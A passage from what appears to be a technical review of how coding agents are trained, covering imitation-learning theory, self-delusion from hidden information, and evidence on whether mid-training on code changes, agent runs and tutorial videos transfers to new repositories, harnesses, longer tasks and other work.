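Here u is the largest number of bad steps that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A bad edit in a Git repository might take three steps to find and undo. With u = 3, the agent in the example takes at most 3 × 50 × 0.01 = 1.5 extra bad steps instead of 25. But if the agent deletes a database that has no backup, even the expert can't finish the task, so u may be close to T and the bound grows quadratically again. The situations the learner gets into may also be harder than the expert's, and then it will take more training to bring ε down to 1%.

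Commit histories can't supply these corrections because they leave out most failed attempts, and the developers aren't available to comment on new ones. Researchers have therefore used a stronger model as the expert. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), a student model begins a software task and the expert model takes over at a random turn, without being told that another model did the earlier work. The paper points out that the student's history includes its own thoughts and actions as well as the state of the code. Two agents with identical files could therefore be in different situations. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) stays closer to the original algorithm. Student and teacher both contribute actions to each run, and the student, a Qwen3 model with 4 or 8 billion parameters, trains on the teacher's choices. In both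 projects, the student learns to recover as another model would, which may differ from how a human developer would.

### The reply from log loss

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that the usual analysis makes plain copying look worse than it is. The standard argument counts how often the learner's choice differs from the expert's. Language models instead train on the negative log probability of the recorded action, known as log loss, which adds up over a run. Suppose that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and let L be the learner's average total log loss on one of the expert's runs. Then

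P(learner matches the expert for the whole run) ≥ e^(−L)

If L is 0.05, the learner matches the expert for the whole run at least 95% of the time, whether the run has 50 steps or 500. Errors can't compound in those matching runs because the learner never leaves the expert's path.

Of course, keeping L at 0.05 over 500 steps requires a much lower loss per step. The main result of Foster and colleagues is that this need not take more demonstrations. For n demonstrations, a total reward between 0 and R, and a set Π of policies that the learner could represent, the shortfall in reward is at most about

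R log|Π| / n

If the reward is 1 when the tests pass and 0 otherwise, R is 1 and the number of steps, T, doesn't appear. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, R equals T and the shortfall grows linearly with T. The older analysis has an extra factor of T in both cases.

The two results are compatible because Ross and Bagnell fix the error rate per step as the task gets longer, while Foster and colleagues fix the number of demonstrations. A demonstration of a longer task contains more actions to learn from, but the extra actions help only if the learner uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. With a separate policy for each step, the extra factor of T returns.

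The researchers tested the prediction with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the gap between learner and expert did not grow with task length. Results from simplified language generation experiments were mostly consistent with this, though the researchers call them more nuanced.

Records of programming break some of the theory's assumptions. The theory assumes that the learner could represent the expert's policy exactly. The result above also requires an expert who always makes the same choice in the same situation, but different developers fix the same bug in different ways. For experts who vary, Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth is sometimes unavoidable when every step earns a reward, although growth becomes linear if mistakes are recoverable in roughly DAgger's sense. The theory also assumes that the learner sees everything the expert's choice depends on.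 Commits rarely include all of this information, because the developer may have used a debugger, talked to a colleague or written the faulty code the week before.

### When the expert knew something that the record leaves out

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) argues that more demonstrations can't solve the problem that missing information creates. Its example is two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog, but the argument also applies to a bug that is equally likely to be in file A or file B.

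The recorded developer always knew which file was at fault, edited that file, and saw the tests pass, but the record contains only the edit and the test result. Half of the examples show an edit to file A, the other half show an edit to file B, and the tests pass after every edit. A model trained on these examples correctly learns that each edit has a probability of 0.5 and that the tests always pass afterwards.

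If the model watches the developer edit A, it can infer that A was at fault. By Bayes' rule,

P(fault in A | edit A) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1

When the model itself acts, it has no information about where the bug is, so it picks A at random. The edit appears in its history as a developer's edit would, so the model makes the same inference. It raises the probability that A was at fault to 1 and predicts that the tests will pass. That probability should have stayed at 0.5, because the choice of A was a guess. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

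The error lies in conditioning on an action when the model should treat it as an intervention. To condition on the edit is to ask how often A was at fault in the cases where a developer chose to edit A. To intervene is to set the edit by some process that has no connection with the location of the bug, such as a coin toss. Statisticians write this as do(edit A), and here

P(fault in A | do(edit A)) = P(fault in A) = 0.5

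An intervention still tells the model something once its effects are visible. If the tests fail after the edit to A, the fault must be in B. For θ, the file at fault, and o, the test result, the two ways of updating are

conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

The middle factor in the first line is the evidence from the edit itself, which the second line omits. Both lines include the evidence from the tests, so real test output can correct a deluded model if that evidence is strong enough.

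How strong it must be depends on how good the recorded developers were. In the original example, they never edited the wrong file, so no record shows an edit to A followed by a failure, and the model has nothing to go on when it meets one. Suppose instead, with invented figures, that the developers chose the right file 95% of the time. Suppose also that the tests pass after 90% of edits to the right file and fail after 90% of edits to the wrong one. The model's belief that A is at fault would then change as follows:

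| What the model has done and seen | Conditioning on its own edits | Treating them as interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Edited A | 95% | 50% |
| Edited A, tests failed | 68% | 10% |
| Edited A, tests failed, edited A again, tests failed again | 82% | 1% |

The conditioning model is more confident in A after the second failure than after the first. Each edit to A counts 19 to 1 in favour of A, because that was the developers' record, while each failure counts only 9 to 1 against it. A model in this position can keep editing the same file indefinitely. If the tests were right 99% of the time, one failure would lower its confidence in A to 16%.

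Ortega and colleagues simulated a similar case with five slot machines. The best machine paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the expert being imitated chose the best one 60% of the time. When the imitator conditioned on its own choices, it settled on the wrong machine in two of the three 20-round runs shown, and in one of them it played that machine 19 times and got five payouts. When it treated its choices as interventions, it tried more machines at first and ended up mostly playing the best one in all three runs shown.

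### How much self-delusion matters for coding agents

The hidden information does less harm when other evidence reveals it. If the crash report names the faulty file, the model has the same information the developer had, and conditioning and intervening give the same answer. For this reason, Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible in many practical domains.

The problem also depends on who produced the record. An agent such as GLM-4.6 has to find the bug from what its tools return. If the trajectory preserves everything the agent read and thought, the agent's guesses appear in the data as guesses, sometimes followed by a failed test. Training on such runs should make a model less likely to treat an edit as proof that the diagnosis was right. This might help explain why agent runs helped more than code changes did in NVIDIA's experiments, but those experiments weren't designed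 to test this explanation.

The reconstructed summaries in *daVinci-Dev* are more exposed to the problem. A language model wrote them with access to the fix, so nearly every summary that names a cause names the right one. A model trained on these documents learns to rely on the diagnosis when it writes the edit. At deployment it has to write the diagnosis itself, and may then rely on its own guess just as heavily. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler example from text, in which a model guesses that a paper's author is "Maxwell" and then treats the name as established in the rest of its output.

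Ortega and colleagues' solution resembles DAgger. The model acts, an expert who knows the hidden fact says what they would have done, and the model learns to predict that answer from its own history. In the file example, after the model has edited A at random and before it has seen any tests, the expert would still name A half the time and B the other half, so the model learns that its own edit carries no information. DAgger was designed to cover unfamiliar situations and would add little for a learner that already predicted the expert perfectly, but when the expert knows something the model doesn't, even a perfect predictor needs the corrections. Ortega and colleagues describe learning to act from recorded demonstrations alone as an open problem in this setting.

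Douglas and colleagues describe another way an accurate predictor can choose badly, which they call predictor-policy incoherence. It arises when someone asks a model for the actions of a successful agent, but most of the agents in its training data were poor. In their card game, a player chooses a heart or a diamond three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first turn wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. Half of random players start with a heart, and half of those win. The other half of the players start with a diamond, but only a quarter of those choose two more. Two thirds of the winners therefore started with a heart, so a model that imitates winners will start with a heart two thirds of the time, even though choosing three diamonds would always win.

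The model's predictions are accurate for the players in its data but not for the model itself. If it had started with a diamond, it would then have imitated winners who started the same way, played two more diamonds, and won. A coding agent might avoid a large restructuring of a program for the same reason, if most recorded attempts went wrong halfway through.

Retraining the model on its own winning games gradually fixes this. The probability of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this retraining reduces both problems, and they show it with small models on simple games. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own attempts, so it may remove some of these errors from coding agents.

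### Do models that act well predict worse?

A good predictor has to preserve uncertainty that an agent can ignore. If developers are evenly split between two correct repairs of last(), the best prediction gives each a 50% probability, but an agent can always write the same one without doing any worse. Over a long program, the agent may do better to keep one style of naming and error handling than to sample a new one for each function.

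*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) looked for a trade-off between predicting text and acting. It compared two open base models, Llama 2 and OLMo, with versions trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. The RLHF models predicted the next token less accurately on nine collections of text, including chat transcripts, which are close to what those models learned to produce. The RLHF models still did worse after both kinds of model were fine-tuned on each collection.

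The RLHF models predicted their own output with high confidence, giving the most likely token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base models. When the researchers sampled 100 answers to the same question, the most common run of ten tokens appeared in about 60 of them. They suggest that the repeated phrases act as an outline, which lets the model rely on what it will write later. They also argue that any model of fixed size must lose some accuracy on other people's text to predict its own this well. The experiments support the narrower claim that RLHF, as developers practised it in 2023 and 2024, made these models worse at predicting other people's text.

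Newer models show a similar decline. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen, Llama and Olmo models on 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Models tuned to follow instructions or to reason nearly always predicted people's choices less well than their base models did. The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction tuning and 0.14 for reasoning, but it grew from 0.02 in the instruction-tuned Qwen2 models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Overconfidence can't fully explain the decline, because the tuned models were also right less often, and becoming more certain of the same answers doesn't change how often a model is right.

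The training objective seems to matter more than whether a model is trained further. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned to predict participants' responses, and it improved by 0.28 standard deviations on experiments it hadn't trained on. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) also supports this. It asked models to produce random answers with stated probabilities and measured the distance between the requested and actual distributions. For OLMo-2, the distance rose at every stage after pretraining, from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after SFT and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. In another family of models, further pretraining on code didn't make models worse at this task, but instruction tuning did. Mid-training on commits is more like the code pretraining than the instruction tuning, so it may avoid the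 trade-off until the later stages.

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports conflicting evidence from a benchmark that tests knowledge of real-world statistics. Instruction-tuned models mostly matched or beat their base models, though all of them did poorly. Knowing a distribution and reproducing it may be separate abilities, and tuning could improve a model's access to what it knows while damaging its ability to reproduce the distribution.

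None of this shows whether better prediction leads to better action. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, tested that directly, although their models predicted observations instead of actions. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The model earned a reward when its prediction of the next observation resembled the real one. In a control run, the reward came from resembling an observation taken from a different moment, and in another it came from a coin toss. The figures are percentages:

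| Training | Correct predictions | Tasks solved in one attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 11.5 | 56.2 |
| Real observations | 57.0 | 37.3 | 83.9 |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3 | 34.6 | 83.2 |
| Coin toss | 52.8 | 30.4 | 87.2 |

Training on the wrong observations made the model much worse at prediction but still produced about 90% of the gain in single attempts. When the model had to write its own commands instead of choosing from a list, both control runs did better than training on real observations. Before training, 63% of the model's steps in the list version failed to produce a valid action, and all three kinds of training cut this below 20%. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to issue usable commands and to stop repeating itself.

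These results come from a small model in simple text worlds and may not carry over to predicting diffs. But they suggest running a control for the mid-training experiments that pairs each commit message with the diff from another commit, to see how much of the gain remains.

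## Does training on code changes carry over to other tasks?

Most of the results so far come from one kind of test, in which an agent repairs Python projects in a harness that its developers chose. Developers who mid-train a model on billions of tokens usually also want it to work on unfamiliar projects and languages, with other people's tools, on jobs that take hours, and perhaps on work unrelated to code. A model can do well at one of these and fail at another, so each needs its own test.

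| Transfer to | What would show it | What else could produce the same result |
|---|---|---|
| New repositories and languages | Training on some projects, or on one language, improves results on others | Pretraining already covered them, or the model has only learned to write valid patches |
| New harnesses | The gain persists with tools the model never used in training | The agent runs in the training data used those tools |
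| Longer tasks | Training on short changes improves work that takes many more steps | Fewer mistakes per step, or long agent runs in the mixture |
| Work other than programming | Scores rise on science questions, web searches or office work | The mixture contained such work, or the model copied a stronger one |

More training can raise scores regardless of the data, so a convincing test of any of the four would include a comparison model trained on the same number of tokens of something else, ideally finished code.

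### New repositories and languages

SWE-bench Verified can test whether training transfers to new repositories if the training data excludes the benchmark's projects. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*. They started with 16.4 million pull requests, excluded every repository in SWE-bench, and kept about two million, which span 12 languages and total 17.7 billion tokens. They rewrote each diff as search-and-replace blocks, checked that the blocks reproduced the new code exactly, and added the text of any linked issue.

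The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, a model that already specialises in code, solved 30.6% of SWE-bench Verified after it was mid-trained and then fine-tuned to follow a simplified Agentless routine. The same model without mid-training solved 17.6%. Part of the gain came from learning the format, since the share of patches that applied without error rose from 81.8% to 95.2%. But among the problems where the patch applied, the share solved also rose, from about 22% to about 32%, so the model had probably learned more than the format.

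Zhu and colleagues trained another version on 17.4 billion tokens of less carefully prepared pull requests, which kept the ordinary diffs, included configuration files and left the issues separate from the changes. That version solved 20.4%, a gain of 2.8 points, compared with a gain of 10.2 points from the carefully prepared data. They did not train a version on finished code, and the model's original pretraining data may have included the test projects.

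Mid-training also raised the model's score from 7.0% to 12.3% on 300 issues from projects in seven languages other than Python. Because the training pull requests already covered 12 languages, this is better evidence of transfer to new projects than to new languages. Training on all 12 languages instead of Python alone raised the score from 27.8% to 30.6% on SWE-bench Verified, which is entirely in Python. However, the Python data had only 3.8 billion tokens, so the larger set may have helped because of its size.

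The cleanest test of whether training carries over to new programming languages used agent runs instead of code changes as training data. *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026) fine-tuned three small models to find the files that an issue concerns. It trained one version of each model on runs in several languages and another on the same number of runs in Python alone. The paper scored them by F1, which penalizes both missed files and wrong ones. On seven other languages, the Python-only versions scored 14.9 points lower when the agent searched with grep, which looks for matching text, but only 2.1 points lower when it used a tool that matches an ordinary-language query to code by meaning.

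An agent using grep has to guess which words a Rust or Go programmer would have written, whereas the other tool does this for it. A model's apparent skill in a language may therefore depend partly on its tools. The experiment measured only file search, and a model that finds the right Rust file still has to fix the code in it.

Two studies that scored complete repairs also found some transfer from Python. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) fine-tuned a model mostly on Python runs. Training it first on runs in which the agent couldn't execute code raised its score from 55.7% to 62.2% on SWE-bench Verified and from 30.8% to 44.1% on SWE-bench Multilingual. The gain was about twice as large on the multilingual test, though some of it may come from the extra training.

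Training on programming languages other than Python still helps. In *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026), a model trained on Python runs solved 43.1% of SWE-bench Multilingual, while one trained on the full multilingual set solved 57.1%. The Python runs were a subset of the full set, so part of the gain may come from having more data rather than more languages. According to *Parallel-SFT* (2026), models often transfer a task well from one human language to another, but results for programming languages have been mixed.

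### New harnesses

Every harness has its own tool names, tool-call format and rules for ending a task. A model that can fix a bug may still fail because it calls a tool that doesn't exist. In an extreme case reported in *Orchard* (2026), Scale-SWE, a model trained in a single harness, produced invalid output in every other harness and had no measurable score there. Yet it solves 64.0% of SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands, according to a comparison in *daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

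Singhal and colleagues took the three versions of NVIDIA's smaller model, Lightning, from their experiment on removing agent traces and tested them in six harnesses after full SFT. The scores are percentages of SWE-bench Verified solved in one attempt:

| Harness | No mid-training | Natural data | Natural data and traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi | 45.7 | 48.8 | 59.9 |
| OpenCode | 52.0 | 50.1 | 63.1 |
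| Hermes | 43.3 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| Codex | 42.1 | 45.9 | 61.1 |
| Claude Code | 46.0 | 50.7 | 60.9 |
| OpenHands | 59.7 | 60.5 | 63.5 |
| Mean | 48.1 | 49.9 | 59.8 |

Natural data raised the mean by 1.8 points, and the traces raised it by another 9.9. Only the first gain could have come from code changes without the traces, and the finished repositories and logs in the natural data may account for some of it. The second gain isn't clearly transfer, because the traces came from more than ten harnesses, including several used in the test. For example, a model trained on thousands of Codex runs is already familiar with Codex when it is tested there.

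Pi and Hermes may be a better test of whether the training helps with unfamiliar harnesses. In an early snapshot of the traces, Codex accounts for 19% of the runs, OpenHands for 14%, OpenCode for 5% and Claude Code for 1%, but neither Pi nor Hermes is named. The model trained on the full mixture still scored 14.2 points higher in Pi and 6.7 higher in Hermes than it did with no mid-training. This suggests that practice with many harnesses helps with others. However, the model could have trained on Pi or Hermes, because the snapshot also contains runs labelled "unknown" or "generic", and the SFT data came from several harnesses that the team doesn't list.

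The measured benefit of mid-training can depend heavily on the harness. After 65 billion tokens of mid-training and short SFT, the larger model, Super, improved by only 0.6 points in OpenHands but by an average of 8.6 points in the five other harnesses, from 54.8% to 63.3%. Mid-training, which here included traces, may have improved the model's ability to work with different tools more than it improved its repairs.

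Zhu and colleagues provide better evidence about code changes alone, since they used no agent runs in mid-training. They fine-tuned models with and without mid-training on pull requests on the same 491 successful OpenHands runs. Mid-training raised the SWE-bench Verified score in OpenHands from 19.5% to 24.7%. The model could use editing skills it learned from static documents in a loop with tools.

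The model was still trained in OpenHands before the test, so this result shows transfer from documents to an agent, but not to a harness the model hadn't seen. The fine-tuning was also very light. In *daVinci-Dev*, the benefit of training on pull requests shrank when SFT improved, and the same could happen here.

*OpenForgeRL* (2026) compares training in one harness with training in several. One model trained, with SFT and then RL, on runs from the ZeroClaw harness. Its score on the same benchmark rose by 3.3 points in OpenClaw and 4.6 in Codex, two harnesses it had not trained in. A second model, trained on the same tasks in all three harnesses, gained 9.5 and 20.3 points. Skills learned in ZeroClaw therefore carried over to the other two harnesses, but training in those harnesses as well raised scores about three to four times as much.

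### Longer tasks

Showing transfer to longer tasks would require training a model on short changes, such as those in most commits, and finding that it improves on work that takes hundreds of steps. But a large gain on long tasks doesn't by itself show that the model has learned anything specific to them.

Take the agent from the previous section that has a 1% chance of a ruinous mistake at each step. If training halves that chance, success rises from 61% to 78% on tasks of 50 steps and from 13% to 37% on tasks of 200. The long tasks gain more, although the agent has only become more careful. If p is the chance of getting one step right and S_T is the chance of completing T steps, then

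S_200 = p^200 = (p^50)^4 = (S_50)^4

A model that also learned skills such as keeping to a plan or revisiting an early decision should do better on long tasks than we would predict from its results on short ones.

NVIDIA's results allow a rough version of this check. It assumes that solving a DeepSWE task is like solving k SWE-bench Verified tasks in a row, with k chosen to match Super's scores without mid-training. After 280 billion tokens of mid-training and full SFT, the gain on SWE-bench Verified predicts a DeepSWE score of about 13.3%, but the actual score was 15.7%. After short SFT, the prediction is about 7.0% and the actual score was 12.4%.

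The excess after full SFT is close to the usual variation between runs, but the excess after short SFT is much larger. So the model may have learned something that matters more on long tasks, although DeepSWE is also harder in other ways that the calculation leaves out. The source of the improvement is also unclear. In the early snapshot, 54% of the agent runs had ten turns or fewer, but 14% had more than 50. The commit histories in the diff data were mostly short, with a median of three commits.

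One possible source of the gains is better use of a limited number of turns. On SWE-bench Verified, Lightning reached the limit of 200 turns in 11 of 1,500 attempts without mid-training and in one after mid-training on 500 billion tokens. But Zhu and colleagues' agent took more turns after mid-training on pull requests, averaging 38.4 instead of 34.1, and it got stuck in a loop in 24.7% of its runs instead of 23.7%. It still solved more problems, although the training hadn't reduced looping, one of the most common failures of long runs.

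Recorded runs seem more likely than code changes to teach persistence. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) found that, with the amount of training data held fixed, training on longer runs substantially improved results on 50 of the easier SWE-bench problems. RL may also help. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), whose tests include builds that take several hours, concludes that RL taught its model a way of finishing work more than knowledge of any field.

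### Science and mathematics

*daVinci-Dev* makes the strongest claim about work other than programming. It tested its models after training them on Python pull requests and agent runs, but before SFT. The 72B model's score rose from 64.3% to 76.7% on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, from 43.3% to 44.9% on GPQA, which has expert-level science questions, and from 19.3% to 19.8% on SciBench, which has university-level science problems. The paper suggests that the logic of software engineering "fosters fundamental reasoning skills that generalize beyond code".

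The large gain on HumanEval isn't evidence of transfer to other work, because HumanEval is also a programming test. The gains on science tests are small. When Fu and colleagues tested the same base model on SciBench, they got 20.3%, higher than the *daVinci-Dev* score after training. Differences in how the two teams ran the test therefore changed the score by more than the reported gain. The 32B model improved more on SciBench, from 18.5% to 20.5%, but less on GPQA.

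Fu and colleagues also show that a model can make larger gains without mid-training on code changes. They fine-tuned the same two base models on about 13,000 runs in which GLM-4.7 worked on Python projects. These are the results for the 72B model, in percent:

| Test | *daVinci-Dev*, before and after | Fu and colleagues, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 64.3, 76.7 | 66.8, 76.3 |
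| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 37.8, 39.3 | 37.8, 45.9 |
| SciBench (science problems) | 19.3, 19.8 | 20.3, 25.0 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | Not reported | 60.4, 72.6 |

Fu and colleagues give an explanation similar to the one in *daVinci-Dev*. They suggest that planning and breaking down problems while debugging also helps with mathematics. They point out that scores hardly changed on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and rose only slightly on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. This fits the idea that the model became better at working through problems without learning new facts.

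However, GLM-4.7 is far more capable than the Qwen2.5 base model, and its runs are examples of how a capable model sets out its work. A base model has also had little practice at answering questions directly. It might therefore have gained as much from training on 13,000 of GLM-4.7's answers to ordinary questions, with no agent or repository involved. *daVinci-Dev* has the same weakness, because its training mixture also contained text by stronger models.

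Extra training on ordinary code could also explain the HumanEval results, since each pull-request document contains whole Python files and *daVinci-Dev* has no control trained on as much ordinary code. Zeng and colleagues included such a control and found only a small difference on HumanEval.

Still, the amount of code can't be the whole explanation. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, mid-training on carefully prepared pull requests raised HumanEval from 54.1% to 59.8%, while mid-training on nearly the same number of tokens from a cruder version lowered it to 47.6%. Both sets consisted of code changes, so the comparison shows that preparation matters, but not whether training on changes is better than training on finished files. Zhu and colleagues attribute the decline to the cruder set's raw diffs, but that set also differed in its configuration files and its treatment of issues.

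NVIDIA's results are hard to reconcile with a general improvement in reasoning. Super's average scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, code and common sense each changed by at most 1.2 points after 65 billion tokens. Lightning's score on MATH-500 fell from 79.7% to 61.7% after 100 billion tokens at the learning rate the team chose, which favoured results as an agent. At a rate five times lower, it fell only to 78.8%. The team measured these scores before SFT, which may restore some of the loss, but they show that a model can get worse at mathematics during the same training that makes it a better agent.

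### Searching the web and working at a terminal

BrowseComp asks an agent to find obscure facts on the web. After full SFT, Super scored 61.8% without mid-training and 64.8% with 280 billion tokens of it. The gain after short SFT was also three points. But 3% of the runs in the early snapshot were search tasks, and Perplexity, a company that makes an AI search engine, contributed some of the traces, so the model may have become better at searching by practising it. Both versions had the same SFT, so the searches in the SFT data can't explain the difference.

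Command-line tasks are closer to programming, but they often involve something other than editing code. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,300 agent runs in software projects. The model's average score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 across two harnesses rose from 47.0% to 50.0%. That gain is equivalent to fewer than three of the benchmark's 89 tasks, and it is smaller than the 3.9-point spread reported for the original model's score of 46.2% in one harness. Scores rose in both harnesses, which makes the result a little more believable, but training on NVIDIA's natural data lowered Lightning's score on an earlier version of the benchmark.

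*Fine-Tuning Web Agents* (Caccia, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024) found that transfer can be narrow even within one kind of work. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 32,000 successful runs by larger models. The runs came from WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks on ServiceNow's platform, such as filling in a form or sorting a list.

When the researchers tested the model on kinds of task it hadn't trained on, it became good at new forms, which resembled those in its training data. It still did poorly at navigation, even when the training data contained similar tasks, and it often failed to improve on types of task that the original model couldn't do at all. Some of what it learned also depended on the exact prompt. After 10,240 training examples, when asked to change the current user, it always began by clicking an element called "a324", which was the sample action in its instructions. It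 no longer used the page's contents to choose that action.

By then the model had also stopped writing down its reasoning and could complete only one task. Training longer had made it imitate the format of the runs at the expense of the judgement behind them. Caccia and colleagues found no reliable link between how well the model predicted the larger models' actions and how well it did the tasks. On familiar tasks with new details, the learning rate that gave the worst predictions produced the best agent. The model was small by current standards, and training only on runs that included written reasoning worked better than the other mixtures they tried. But a model trained on commits could fail in the same way, since it might learn what a typical fix looks like without learning to check whether the bug in front of it is typical.

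### An experiment with equal token counts

To find out what code changes contribute, researchers could take one base model and mid-train five versions of it for 50 billion tokens each:

| Version | Ordinary code | Code changes | Agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 billion | None | None |
| B | None | 50 billion | None |
| C | None | None | 50 billion |
| D | 45 billion | None | 5 billion |
| E | None | 45 billion | 5 billion |

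If B did better than A, code changes would be more useful than the same amount of finished code. If E did better than D, they would still be more useful when the model also learns from agent runs, as most models now do. C would show how much agent runs help on their own. NVIDIA's team says it has expanded its collection of traces to about 90 billion tokens, so a version with 50 billion would not need to repeat any.

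The ordinary code should be the finished versions of the same files that the code changes edit, accompanied by the same issues and discussions. Otherwise, B might do better because it was trained on more bug reports. The researchers would also need to match the number of tokens that count towards the loss across models. In NVIDIA's examples of edits to several files, only 51% of tokens count, so two models could be given the same amount of text but learn from different amounts of it.

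To test each kind of transfer, the researchers would need to hold some data back from every stage after pretraining, including SFT. They could leave out all code in two languages, all runs from one harness and all web searches, and then test the models on those. To test transfer to longer tasks, they could limit training runs to 50 turns and compare the models' results on much longer tasks with what their results on short tasks would predict. Training a sixth version on the agent's answers to ordinary questions would show whether gains in science come from learning to act or from copying a stronger model.

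Each version would need several training runs. When NVIDIA retested its fine-tuned base model, the score was 1.5 points higher than the first time, about as large as most of the effects that researchers have attributed to code changes after strong SFT. Three runs of each of the five main versions would take 750 billion tokens of mid-training, 1.5 times as many as NVIDIA's longest run on Lightning. Giving each run the team's short SFT would add 495 billion tokens.

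## Does the method work on records other than code?

Commits are unusually easy to train on because Git stores the exact edit, the code before it, and a message roughly describing its purpose. A video of someone using a computer shows the screen but not the keys they pressed, and people who research a question on the web rarely publish their searches. To train on these activities, researchers have to infer the missing actions, record new ones, or have a model write them.

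### Inferring actions from video

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, inferred actions from videos of Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and turn them into tools. The team, mostly at OpenAI, worked in three steps:

1. They paid people to play while software logged every key press and mouse movement. On 1,962 hours of these recordings, they trained an inverse dynamics model, which looks at a stretch of video and infers what the player did at each moment.
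2. They found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video on the web and kept about 70,000, leaving out other game modes and footage with overlays such as the player's face. The inverse dynamics model then labelled this video with actions.
3. They trained a second model, the policy, to predict those labels from the video so far.

If o_t is the frame at time t and T is the length of the clip, the policy π minimises

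Σ_t −log π(a_t | o_1, …, o_t), where a_t ~ p_IDM(a_t | o_1, …, o_T)

The labelling model is given frames from after the action, which makes identifying the action much easier than predicting it. If the inventory screen appears in the next frame, the player must have just pressed the key that opens it. The policy has to infer what the player wanted in order to predict that press. The labelling model got 90.6% of key presses right on recordings it hadn't trained on, and it needed about a hundredth as much data as a policy trained on the same recordings. Baker and colleagues estimate that 100 hours of logged play, costing about $2,000, would have been enough, because labels from models trained on more gave little further improvement.

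The policy learned to chop down trees and make planks, and occasionally made a crafting table, which players need for most tools. It made 0.19 tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. After fine-tuning on recordings of people building simple houses, it also made stone tools. A smaller version, fine-tuned on videos of the early game and then trained with reinforcement learning, made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games, while human players made one in 12%.

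Prediction loss was a poor guide to performance, as in the office tasks that Caccia and colleagues studied. After seven passes through the data, the policy's loss on the paid players' recordings began to rise, but the policy didn't play any worse, and versions from later in training did better after fine-tuning. Users also couldn't ask the policy to do a particular task, because its training examples contained nothing like a commit message. In a preliminary experiment, adding the videos' closed captions made it only "weakly steerable".

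### Screen recordings

Software tutorials are more like commits, because they have titles and the presenter usually explains each step. *VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu et al., 2025) applied the same method to 39,000 tutorials from YouTube. One model finds each click, scroll or burst of typing in the video, and another fills in the details, such as where the click landed or what was typed. Both models learned from recordings with logged input, and the first used 154 hours of them. Together they extracted 1.52 million steps from the tutorials.

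GPT-5 then wrote a short thought to go before each step. Its input included the action, the screen before and after it, and a minute of the presenter's speech on either side. It therefore had access to what came next, as did the model that summarised pull requests for *daVinci-Dev*.

The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen vision-language model on 26 billion tokens of this data, and then on 8 billion tokens of logged human demonstrations. The model completed 14.1% of the 369 desktop tasks in OSWorld-Verified within 20 steps, compared with 9.3% when trained only on the human demonstrations. Allowing 50 steps raised the first score to 15.8% and left the second unchanged. Lu and colleagues attribute the gain from extra steps to the length of the tutorials, which average 39 steps.

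These gains are surprising given how many labels were wrong or missing:

| Action | Share of actions found | Share with correct details |
|---|---|---|
| Scroll | 80% | 74% |
| Click | 76% | 71% |
| Type text | 64% | 67% |
| Drag | 52% | 37% |
| Press a key | 8% | 36% |
| All | 70% | 66% |

The middle column comes from recordings with logged input, and the last comes from a manual check of 500 labels on YouTube videos. If the two kinds of error are independent, fewer than half of the presenters' actions entered the data correctly. Even so, training on half of the video data raised the 50-step score from 9.3% to 13.3%, and training on all of it raised the score to 15.7%. The team didn't train a comparison model on the same amount of other data, so some of the improvement may come from the thoughts GPT-5 generated or from a small set of exercises in locating items on the screen.

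Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Watch and Learn*, tested the effect of label quality more directly. They had a program browse live web pages and save the screen before and after each of its actions. This gave them more than 600,000 examples with known actions and no human labelling. A model trained on these examples then labelled 53,125 tutorials. For comparison, the team labelled the same videos with an earlier method, TongUI, which asks an existing computer-use agent, UI-TARS, what the action was. The scores are percentages of tasks completed:

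| Model | Benchmark | No video training | TongUI labels | *Watch and Learn* labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | OSWorld-Verified | 1.9 | 5.4 | 13.0 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 7B | OSWorld-Verified | 27.3 | 23.8 | 31.1 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 7B | WindowsAgentArena | 18.1 | 12.9 | 24.0 |

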